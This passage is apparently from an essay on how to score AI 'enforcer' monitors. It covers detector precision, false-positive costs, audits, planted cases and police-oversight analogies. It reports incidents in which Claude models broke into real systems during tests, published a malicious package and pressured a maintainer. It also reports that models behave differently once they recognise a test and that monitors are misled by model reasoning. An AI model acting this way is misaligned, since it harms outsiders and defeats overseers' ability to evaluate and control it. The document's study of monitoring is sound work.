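| Detector | Flags per 1,000 runs | Precision | Rogue runs flagged | Rogue runs flagged in time |
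|---|---|---|---|---|
| 847 suspicious text patterns | 785 | 9% | 86% | 20% |
| Patterns first, then a language model for unclear cases | 470 | 13% | 76% | 30% |
| 23 types of rule on permitted behaviour | 249 | 8% | 24% | 2% |
| Language model judging every step | 129 | 60% | 95% | 85% |

An operator who chose by number of flags would pick the pattern matcher over the language model. The language model is better in every other column, so there is no trade-off, unlike the choice involving version B. Even so, the language model's precision would fall below 2% if only one run in 1,000 were rogue.

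Most of the pattern matcher's flags came before the agent had done anything wrong, by an average of five steps. But it also flagged 78% of the clean runs, and its timing was no better than picking a step at random, so it was not predicting the misbehaviour. A metric based on average response time from the first rogue action would still rank it well ahead of the language model, whose flags came less than half a step early on average.

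Counting every early flag as a false alarm may sometimes be unfair, because an agent could give real warning signs before its first violation. *PreAct-Bench* tests whether monitors can predict violations before they happen. The clean counterparts help distinguish real predictions from false alarms, since a detector that flags both runs of a pair has not told them apart.

The language model also did better on some kinds of misbehaviour than others. All of its detections of destructive actions and of cryptocurrency mining or similar theft of computing power were timely, compared with 72% for agents that gave themselves extra permissions. These figures are rough because there were only about 18 rogue runs of each kind, but they suggest that an enforcer could raise its score by concentrating on obvious violations. AI models wrote the runs, which are cleaner than real logs.

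### Harmless programs that behave like agents

A detector may not be able to tell two programs apart by their behaviour, even if it records that behaviour perfectly. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, looked for AI agents that employees run on company computers without approval. A typical agent keeps a connection open to a remote service and runs commands on the computer, but so do administrators' maintenance scripts and programs that download and install software.

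They argue that every agent has a "behavioural twin", the same program connected to a service that isn't an AI, so a rule that looks only at processes and connections has to flag both or neither. To test this, they ran 12 artificial agents, three other AI components and nine harmless workloads five times each on a Windows computer. Two behaviour-only rules flagged every harmless twin. Their own detector also checks which service the program is talking to. It flagged no twins and found every agent in most of the runs.

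Detection based on identity can also miss agents. The detector can recognise some AI services only while the service's name is still stored on the computer, which lasts one to five minutes. It caught an agent that connected intermittently in only about one scan in three. Canale and Soulis say their test is too small to rank detectors. The detector also looks for unapproved agents, which may be doing nothing wrong, and it shows users a notice without blocking anything.

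A security tester and an intruder may type the same commands and differ only in whether they have permission. If an enforcer AI can't see who authorised the work, more training on behaviour won't help it tell them apart. Scoring it by the number of removals would then push it towards flagging both, since it scores nothing for flagging neither.

### Claude's break-ins during Anthropic's tests

In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had to find a secret on a target machine. They were told they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration gave them access. The usual cyber safeguards were off, which Anthropic calls standard for such tests.

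In the worst case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used passwords leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database. The model wrote throughout that it was in a simulation.

Anthropic reran parts of the episode with edited evidence. Clearer signs that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but barely changed what it did, and only unambiguous proof made it stop. Other copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer outputs without the earlier steps were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real. So having a task to finish changed how the model interpreted the evidence. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, and uses "recklessness" for the willingness to do harm for the sake of the task.

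An enforcer that has to remove rogue agents to finish its task might read an ambiguous log as proof of guilt, for the same reason that Mythos 5 read a real network as a fake one. A fresh copy of the enforcer that sees only the log could check that reading. Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was allowed to attack, because the company shared a name with the fictional target. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

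In July, Anthropic had described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. It now says it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own words. One of its new monitors made the same mistake in a later test, missing the Mythos 5 incident because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that nothing real was at stake. An enforcer that reads a suspect's reasoning could fail to make a correct removal for the same reason, and an operator who relies on the enforcer's reasons for a removal could also be misled. Anthropic's live monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

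These incidents are limited evidence about the effects of training on a score. Anthropic could not find a single cause. Biased reasoning appeared in its reinforcement learning runs, but if the rewards had taught it, one would expect it to become more common as training went on, and it did not. More alignment training reduced it. In a reconstruction of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time and two newer models about 30%. However, the newer models' output described the setting as simulated each time, so their behaviour on a real network could differ.

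The search for the incidents is a good example of how to use flags. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident, which it found only after discovering more transcripts with internet access. It then scanned about 481 million. A crude first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Millions of flags for four incidents would have been a disaster if each flag had shut something down. But the flags were a reasonable way to decide what to read next, and nobody had to count them as successes.

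### The missing experiment

None of these studies selects the enforcers that remove the most targets and then checks what they removed. Such an experiment would be fairly easy to run, because Rosu and Wang's training environment already has both harmless targets and targets with planted misbehaviour. Researchers would mainly need to give the auditor a way to remove them.

1. Start with perhaps 20 versions of one enforcer that differ slightly in their instructions or in how much suspicion they need before acting.
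2. Let each version examine the same large group of agents. A few are rogue, and only the researchers know which.
3. Copy the versions with the most removals, with small random changes, and discard the rest.
4. Repeat for ten or more rounds with new agents, recording the detection rate, the false-positive rate and the precision each time.

A second group of enforcers should go through the same rounds with survivors chosen at random, because random changes alone can make a small population drift. A third group should be retrained on removals to show how much worse retraining is than selection. The researchers could also let some enforcers write their own incident logs or message the agents they examine, then look for mild labels and staged offences. They should repeat the experiment several times, since one lucky version could decide the outcome of a single run.

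Theory gives one idea of what to expect. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) models a family of AI copies that share one policy. In each generation, people reward one of two actions and discard the copies that took the other. All the copies face the same conditions, so if they all choose the unrewarded action, the whole family disappears. In the simplest case of such a model, if people reward removal with probability p and the copies choose it with frequency f, the family's long-run growth depends on:

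p ln f + (1 − p) ln(1 − f)

This is highest when f = p. If operators reward the removal of borderline agents in nine rounds out of ten, the family that grows fastest removes 90% of them, even if only one in 100 is rogue, because the formula doesn't include the share that is rogue. If operators reward removal every time, the best policy is to remove every borderline agent.

Real models might not follow the formula. Their earlier training may make them reluctant to accuse a harmless agent, and small changes to their instructions may not overcome that. The versions could also differ so little in suspicion that selection has almost no effect. If the false-positive rate stayed level for ten rounds while removals and detection both rose, that would be good evidence against the body-count problem, at least for selection without retraining. If the false-positive rate rose well above that of the group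 chosen at random, the case for the problem would no longer depend on analogy.

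## Ways to score enforcers, and what each one costs

Operators have to choose between enforcers before anyone has run that experiment. Several methods are better than counting removals, but each takes time or money, and each can fail.

### A price for each mistake

The simplest remedy is to subtract points for wrongful removals. Versions A and B in the earlier example each examined a million instances, 1,000 of them rogue. If an enforcer earns 10 points for stopping a rogue instance and loses 1 for removing a harmless one, A scores about 7,500 (8,000 minus 500) and B scores −990 (9,000 minus 9,990). B removed far more instances than A, but it scores below the zero that an enforcer would get for removing nothing.

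The ranking depends on the weights.

| Points for each rogue instance stopped | Version A | Version B | Version that removes everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7,500 | −990 | −989,000 |
| 50 | 39,500 | 35,010 | −949,000 |
| 95 | 75,500 | 75,510 | −904,000 |
| 200 | 159,500 | 170,010 | −799,000 |

The weights also imply how sure an enforcer should be before it acts. Suppose that stopping a rogue instance earns w points and a wrongful removal costs 1. If an agent has a probability p of being rogue, removing it raises the expected score when pw is greater than 1 − p, which means:

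p > 1 / (1 + w)

At 10 points, an enforcer should remove any agent with more than a 9% chance of being rogue. At 95 points, a chance of just over 1% is enough. An operator who finds it absurd to stop agents that are almost certainly harmless should lower the points.

Whoever chooses the weights may favour a particular enforcer. The vendor of an aggressive enforcer will argue that rogue instances are extremely dangerous, and so may a security team that is blamed for break-ins but not for interrupted payrolls. Operators can limit this bias by fixing the weights before they see any results, or by comparing the versions at several weights. Here A wins if a rogue instance is worth anything up to about 94 points, so people who disagree about whether it is worth 10 or 50 can still agree on A.

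Giving every wrongful removal the same penalty is also crude, because stopping a payroll agent does more harm than stopping an idle test program. Separate penalties would be more accurate but would give people more to argue about. Neither approach helps unless the operator knows which removals were wrongful.

### Auditing removals and auditing misses

To find out, the operator can draw a random sample of removals and have somebody outside the enforcement team judge each one. If the adjudicator reviews n removals and the precision is P, the margin of error at the usual 95% confidence is about:

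1.96 × √(P(1 − P) / n)

With 200 reviews, the margin of error is at most 7 percentage points either way, which is easily small enough to distinguish A, with a precision of 62%, from B, with 8%. Distinguishing two versions that differ by two points would take about 4,600 reviews of each, but A made only 1,300 removals.

The same sample gives the false-positive rate. If 38% of A's 1,300 removals are wrongful, A removed about 500 of the 999,000 harmless instances, or 0.05%.

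In Smaldino and McElreath's simulation, checking published findings did not stop research methods from getting worse, because a few careless laboratories escaped detection. Checking a sample of every version's removals makes a careless version less likely to escape, because it estimates each version's error rate and doesn't depend on catching a particular mistake.

Misses are far harder to measure. Version A leaves about 998,700 instances alone, of which 200 are rogue, or one in 5,000. To find ten rogue instances, an adjudicator would have to review about 50,000. At ten minutes each, that is more than 8,000 hours, or roughly four years of work for one person. Even then, with a count of only ten, the true number of misses could plausibly be anywhere from about 100 to 370. Version B's 100 misses would fall in or near that range, so the review might not show which version misses fewer.

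Adjudicators make mistakes too. If they wrongly judge one harmless agent in 1,000 to be rogue, 50,000 reviews will produce about 50 false discoveries along with the ten real ones. The operator could save time by reviewing only the agents that a second detector flags. This should turn up more misses per hour, but it skips any rogue agent that evades both detectors, which may be the most dangerous kind.

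### Planted cases and models that recognise them

Planting known cases takes much less work as a way to estimate misses. With 400 planted rogue agents, an operator can measure a detection rate of 80% to within about 4 percentage points. The operator also needs to plant harmless agents to measure false alarms, as antivirus laboratories do with clean files.

Harmless plants are less useful than an audit of real removals for measuring a very low false-positive rate. Version A wrongly removes one harmless instance in 2,000, so 10,000 plants would reveal only about five mistakes. Plants are more useful for difficult cases, such as a security tester whose authorised work looks like an attack.

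All of this assumes that an enforcer treats planted cases like real ones, and recent tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, give reason to doubt that. During one of its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm resulted, according to AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026).

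*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios of this kind. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs. Newer Anthropic models did so far less often, with Opus 5 trying in 1% of runs, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3% and Opus 5.5 in none. But the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that their alignment was being tested, a possibility Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of runs. The researchers therefore could not tell how much of the improvement came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test.

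A model may also recognise a test without writing that it has. When Järviniemi and colleagues later asked Mythos 5 what the task was for, it identified the task as an alignment test 45% of the time, although the question may have prompted the idea.

Tests can also err in the other direction. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it tried to deliver malicious code in 32%. It might have been more careful had it believed the targets were real. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence, because some models also describe their surroundings as simulated when they are in real use.

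Suppose an enforcer wrongly removes 1% of harmless agents in live traffic but never removes one it recognises as a plant. If it recognises 80% of the plants, its false-positive rate in the test will be only 0.2%. An operator can detect this gap by auditing live removals and comparing the two rates. There is no equally easy way to check the detection rate. Building the plants from recordings of real agents should make them harder to recognise, but someone has to keep making new ones.

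Asking the enforcer what it would do is a poor substitute for observing its behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues edited Mythos 5's summary of its earlier work to add evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. The more evidence they added, the more often the model said, when asked, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it still attacked in every sample, even with 16 edits. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

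### A separate judge and a reversible quarantine

Another remedy is to have one system flag suspects and a second system, which gains nothing from a high count, decide what happens to them. Prendergast's rule against paying the same person to diagnose a problem and cure it suggests this split. The table adds a hypothetical judge that upholds 95% of correct flags and 10% of wrong ones. Each rogue instance stopped earns 10 points.

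| | Rogue instances removed | Harmless instances removed | Precision | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version A alone | 800 | 500 | 62% | 7,500 |
| Version A with the judge | 760 | 50 | 94% | 7,550 |
| Version B alone | 900 | 9,990 | 8% | −990 |
| Version B with the judge | 855 | 999 | 46% | 7,551 |

The judge hardly changes A's score but makes B as good as A. So a very suspicious enforcer can be a reasonable choice if somebody reliable checks its flags, but B's judge has to examine 10,890 cases, compared with 1,300 for A's.

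The example assumes that the judge doesn't share the enforcer's blind spots. A second copy of the same model probably would. In Michigan, investigators who applied the same rule as the software still got 44% of their cases wrong. The judge should also work from the raw logs, because an enforcer's explanation may be persuasive but wrong. In one example from Järviniemi and colleagues, Mythos 5 inferred that a software project's maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human programmers use such assistants. The researchers looked for 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, and every one they found supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, a conclusion that would have allowed the attack to continue.

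A careful judge may need minutes or hours, but a rogue agent can do its damage in seconds, so the usual answer is to quarantine the agent first and decide afterwards. A mistake does much less harm if the agent can resume where it stopped. Suppose a wrongful quarantine deducts 0.1 points, where a wrongful removal deducted 1. Without a judge, A would then score 7,950 and B about 8,000, so B would narrowly win. Reversible quarantine therefore justifies a more suspicious enforcer, but only if someone releases the harmless agents.

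If nobody reviews quarantined agents, quarantine has the same effect as removal. A deadline helps, but the operator must decide what happens to cases that miss it. Automatic release lets a rogue agent escape if it waits until the judge is too busy to review its case, while automatic removal punishes harmless agents when the judge falls behind. The Los Angeles police had one year after discovering misconduct to suspend or dismiss an officer. In 1999 they cleared the officers in 60 cases without a hearing because the cases had taken too long.

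### Appeals, and what happened in Los Angeles

An appeal lets the owner of a removed agent ask for a second decision. Owners know what their agents were supposed to do, so they can often explain a log that looks suspicious to everybody else. But many wronged people never appeal, as happened in Michigan and Australia, and the attacker behind a rogue agent can appeal too. Appeals also reveal only wrongful removals, because nobody files one when an enforcer leaves a rogue agent running.

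The Los Angeles police had a similar imbalance after a scandal over serious crimes by anti-gang officers in the Rampart district. From 1998, every complaint against an officer led to an internal investigation. Complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 6,965 in 1998, and the department could not promote or transfer an officer while a complaint was open. In November 2002, with thousands of cases waiting, it let commanders dismiss complaints they considered frivolous, but did not publicise the change.

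*Drive and Wave* (Prendergast, 2021) studies how officers responded to both changes. The title is the officers' name for cruising past in a patrol car without getting involved. The main measure is arrests divided by reported crimes. The comparison group is the Los Angeles Sheriff's Department, which polices other parts of the county and did not change its oversight.

| Measure | 1998 to 2002 | After November 2002 |
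|---|---|---|
| City police: arrests per crime | down 40% | back to the 1998 level by 2006 |
| City police: arrests per serious crime | down 29% | about half the fall reversed by 2006 |
| Sheriff's Department: arrests per crime | changed by 4% at most | changed by 4% at most |
| City police area: homicides | up 49% | down 30% in three years |
| Sheriff's area: homicides | unchanged | up |

Nine of the sheriff's stations are surrounded by areas that the city police patrol, and their arrest rate hardly changed either, so a general change in Los Angeles crime is an unlikely explanation. City police arrests for drugs and prostitution, which often depend on an officer deciding to step in, fell by 40% or more. In a 2003 survey, almost 90% of officers said that many colleagues were not proactive because they feared unfair discipline.

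The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. Prendergast compared individual stations on serious crimes and found a fall of about 26% when each type of crime at each station counted equally, but 12% when the results were weighted by the number of crimes. With only the surrounded stations included, the fall was 21%. The homicide figures are weaker evidence because the trends in the two areas already differed before 1998.

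Fewer arrests can also be an improvement if some of the earlier ones were unjustified. Recorded use of force per serious crime rose by 35% after the department relaxed its scrutiny, so the stricter system may have protected some suspects. The University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute notes that Prendergast does not see the study as an argument against police reform.

Prendergast explains the withdrawal with a small model. In simplified notation, an officer who intends to use no excessive force will get involved if:

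rp + V ≥ c + (1 − φ)S

Here p is how much getting involved raises the chance of an arrest, r is what an arrest is worth to the officer, and c is the cost of the effort. V is the expected penalty for ignoring a crime, and S is the expected penalty if excessive force occurs. φ is the chance that an encounter goes as the officer intends, so 1 − φ is the chance that it gets out of hand anyway.

Raising S deters officers who would choose to use excessive force, but it also makes getting involved riskier for careful ones. With the invented values rp = 2, c = 1, V = 0.5 and φ = 0.9, a careful officer gets involved as long as S is no higher than 15. If S rises to 20, the officer won't get involved unless V rises to at least 1. V seems to have been very low in Los Angeles, where only 9 of the 71 neglect-of-duty complaints upheld in early 2005 concerned a failure to investigate properly. One of Prendergast's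 suggestions, checking unsolved cases at random, would raise V.

Scoring an enforcer AI only by upheld appeals would also favour inaction, even though the AI doesn't fear for its career, because a version that removes nothing can never lose an appeal. Retraining an enforcer with a penalty for wrongful removals and no reward for correct ones would teach it to do nothing. Including planted rogue agents in the same round, and penalising the enforcer for missing them, gives it a reason to act.

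The operator must also decide who hears the appeals. Prendergast's *Selection and Oversight in the Public Sector* describes a choice between internal overseers, who are biased against the public, and external ones, who make officials worry too much about an investigation. The Los Angeles figures suggest that internal bias can be severe. Across the fourth quarters of 2006, 2007 and 2008, the department upheld none of 150 complaints of racial profiling and 8 of 821 about unauthorised force. It upheld 274 of 315 complaints about avoidable car collisions, which the department itself usually filed. Some of the public's complaints were surely harder to prove. Even so, a vendor that rejects 99% of appeals hasn't shown that its enforcer is 99% accurate.

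### Outcomes that the enforcer cannot edit

An operator can avoid many of these disputes by measuring harm directly, using records that the enforcer has no permission to change. These might cover money lost, customer data found for sale, or uses of a decoy password.

But serious harm is rare and slow to appear. Suppose 2% of missed rogue instances cause damage that somebody eventually notices. Version A would then lead to four such incidents a year on average, and version B to two. By chance alone, B would still have at least as many incidents as A in more than a quarter of years. The number of incidents also depends on how many attackers turn up, which has nothing to do with the enforcer.

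*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) discusses a similar difficulty with self-driving cars. Early indicators are quick to collect but may not reflect what causes accidents, and more meaningful measures may arrive too late. For enforcers, harm is probably more useful for investigating why a particular break-in succeeded than for ranking versions every month.

### Secrecy, chance and rules fixed afterwards

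Manheim also describes several ways to make a score harder to game. They were designed mainly for people, and some work less well on software.

The most obvious method is to keep the measure secret. People can't aim for a measure they don't know about, so they have to guess what their employer really wants. Secrecy doesn't last, however, because people can work out the measure from who gets rewarded, and managers whose own results depend on it may leak it. Secrecy could stop a vendor from tuning its enforcer to a particular test. But it doesn't prevent selection for removals, because a version can win on removals without knowing that they count. In retraining, the model learns what counts from the rewards.

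Randomisation leaves part of the score to chance, for example by drawing the weights at the end of the month. This makes it less worthwhile to exploit any single part. Under the antivirus award system, a vendor with exactly ten false alarms had little reason to reduce them further. If the limit could fall anywhere between five and fifteen, every false alarm removed would improve the vendor's chances. Manheim warns that people may find such a system unfair or confusing. Random weights also average out over many rounds of selection. If a wrongful removal loses an enforcer no points in half the rounds and two points in the others, the long-run effect is much like deducting one point every time, but luck affects each ranking more.

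Diversification, or using several measures, protects things that a single score would leave out, but it fails if the same trick raises every score. Manheim's example is testing pupils in more subjects, which doesn't help if they cheat on every test. Removals, flags and speed share this weakness, because a lower threshold for suspicion can improve all three. Adding planted misses and audited mistakes is more useful, because lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases mistakes.

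Combining measures into one figure can also reverse a ranking. Suppose version C faces 900 well-hidden rogues and 100 crude ones, and catches 50% of the hidden and 95% of the crude. Version D faces 100 hidden and 900 crude, and catches 40% of the hidden and 90% of the crude. C is better at both kinds but catches only 55% overall, while D catches 85%. An operator can prevent this by giving both versions the same cases or reporting each kind separately.

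An operator can leave part of the scoring rule undecided until after a trial, then discard a measure that somebody has clearly gamed or decide how much weight each measure gets. This is close to keeping the rule secret, but the operator can explain the final rule openly. A vendor who expects this has less reason to game any of the measures. But an operator with a favourite can choose whichever rule makes that version win. Manheim suggests using a decision-maker who isn't directly involved, or announcing in advance how a random draw will settle the matter.

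Finally, an operator can set a minimum standard instead of seeking the highest score. For instance, it could pass every version that catches at least 75% of planted rogues and wrongly removes no more than 0.1% of harmless agents, then choose among those on price. This removes the reward for extreme scores. However, a limit can become a target. Manheim cites limits on airline crews' working hours, which led airlines to schedule crews as close to the legal maximum as possible. Similarly, an enforcer's false-positive rate might drift from 0.02% up to 0.1% because the rule doesn't discourage it.

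### Measures kept out of the choice

An operator can also use a good measure only to monitor how things are going, and keep it out of both selection and retraining. Blanken and Lepore showed with military metrics that a measure can be informative and still reward the wrong actions. If the measure doesn't affect which versions are kept, the operator gets the information without rewarding those actions.

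An operator could check for metric gaming with a set of planted cases that nobody uses for training. If an enforcer's ordinary score rises over several rounds while its results on these reserved cases get worse, that is good evidence of gaming. The reserved cases also give a fairer estimate of how good the winning enforcer is. Manheim and Garrabrant argue that selecting by any inexact metric means selecting partly for luck, but luck on one set of cases won't carry over to a fresh set.

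The reserved test gives less protection each time the operator acts on its result. Suppose a bad version has a 5% chance of passing by luck. If the operator rejects each version that fails and tries another, the chance that at least one of 20 bad versions passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. By then the operator is using the reserved test as one more selection score. To preserve the protection, the operator has to use the test rarely and replace its cases now and then, which is expensive.

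People are also tempted to use a good measure for everything. In Manheim's example, researchers found a British reading test useful for identifying young children who needed help, but it soon became a way to grade teachers and schools. An operator who keeps a measure in reserve also gives up information that might have led to a better choice. If there are only a few hundred planted cases, setting half of them aside may be hard to justify.

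### Better numbers or more judgement

Manheim thinks most of these problems call for better metrics. The historian Jerry Muller, who wrote *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018), is more sceptical and criticises what he calls metric fixation. Manheim quotes him as writing that "Not all problems are soluble, and even fewer are soluble by metrics." For enforcer AI, Muller's approach might mean having experienced people read some of each version's cases and decide which version they trust.

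A good reader can notice things that nobody thought to count, such as an enforcer that provokes agents into behaving suspiciously. Rosu and Wang's experiment gives this view some support, since their auditor did better when a judge compared whole investigations than when it earned points for alarming findings. Manheim also cites research on civil servants that found autonomy more effective than close measurement. That finding is less relevant here because it concerns people's own motivation, which rewards and monitoring can weaken. It may apply to the security staff who run an enforcer, but the software has no obvious equivalent.

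The main argument for numbers is that some differences between versions can't be seen by reading cases. Nobody can learn how many rogue agents a version missed by reading about the ones it removed. It would also be hard to distinguish a false-positive rate of 0.05% from one of 0.1% by reading a few dozen cases, yet the higher rate means about 500 more wrongful removals per million instances. Judgement can also be biased. When Los Angeles commanders gained the discretion to dismiss complaints, it took statistics to show how rarely the department upheld complaints from the public.

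A supporter of Muller could answer that every improved metric here already depends on judgement, because people have to set the weights, decide which removals were wrong and invent realistic planted cases. Reducing all that to one number would discard much of what they learned and give everyone a target to exploit. Manheim partly agrees, writing that it may be better to wait, or to drop rewards based on measurement, than to introduce a poor system too early.

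The two sides disagree less about choosing between finished versions than about retraining. To choose a version, an operator can look at error rates, read the cases and then decide without a formula. Retraining by reinforcement needs a reward for each attempt, even if that reward comes from a judge's opinion, so an operator who trusts no such reward can only decline to retrain that way.

As a compromise, Manheim suggests using most metrics as feedback but not in rewards. If an enforcer's removals doubled overnight, someone would read a sample of the new cases before deciding whether to keep that version, change its threshold or look for an attack.
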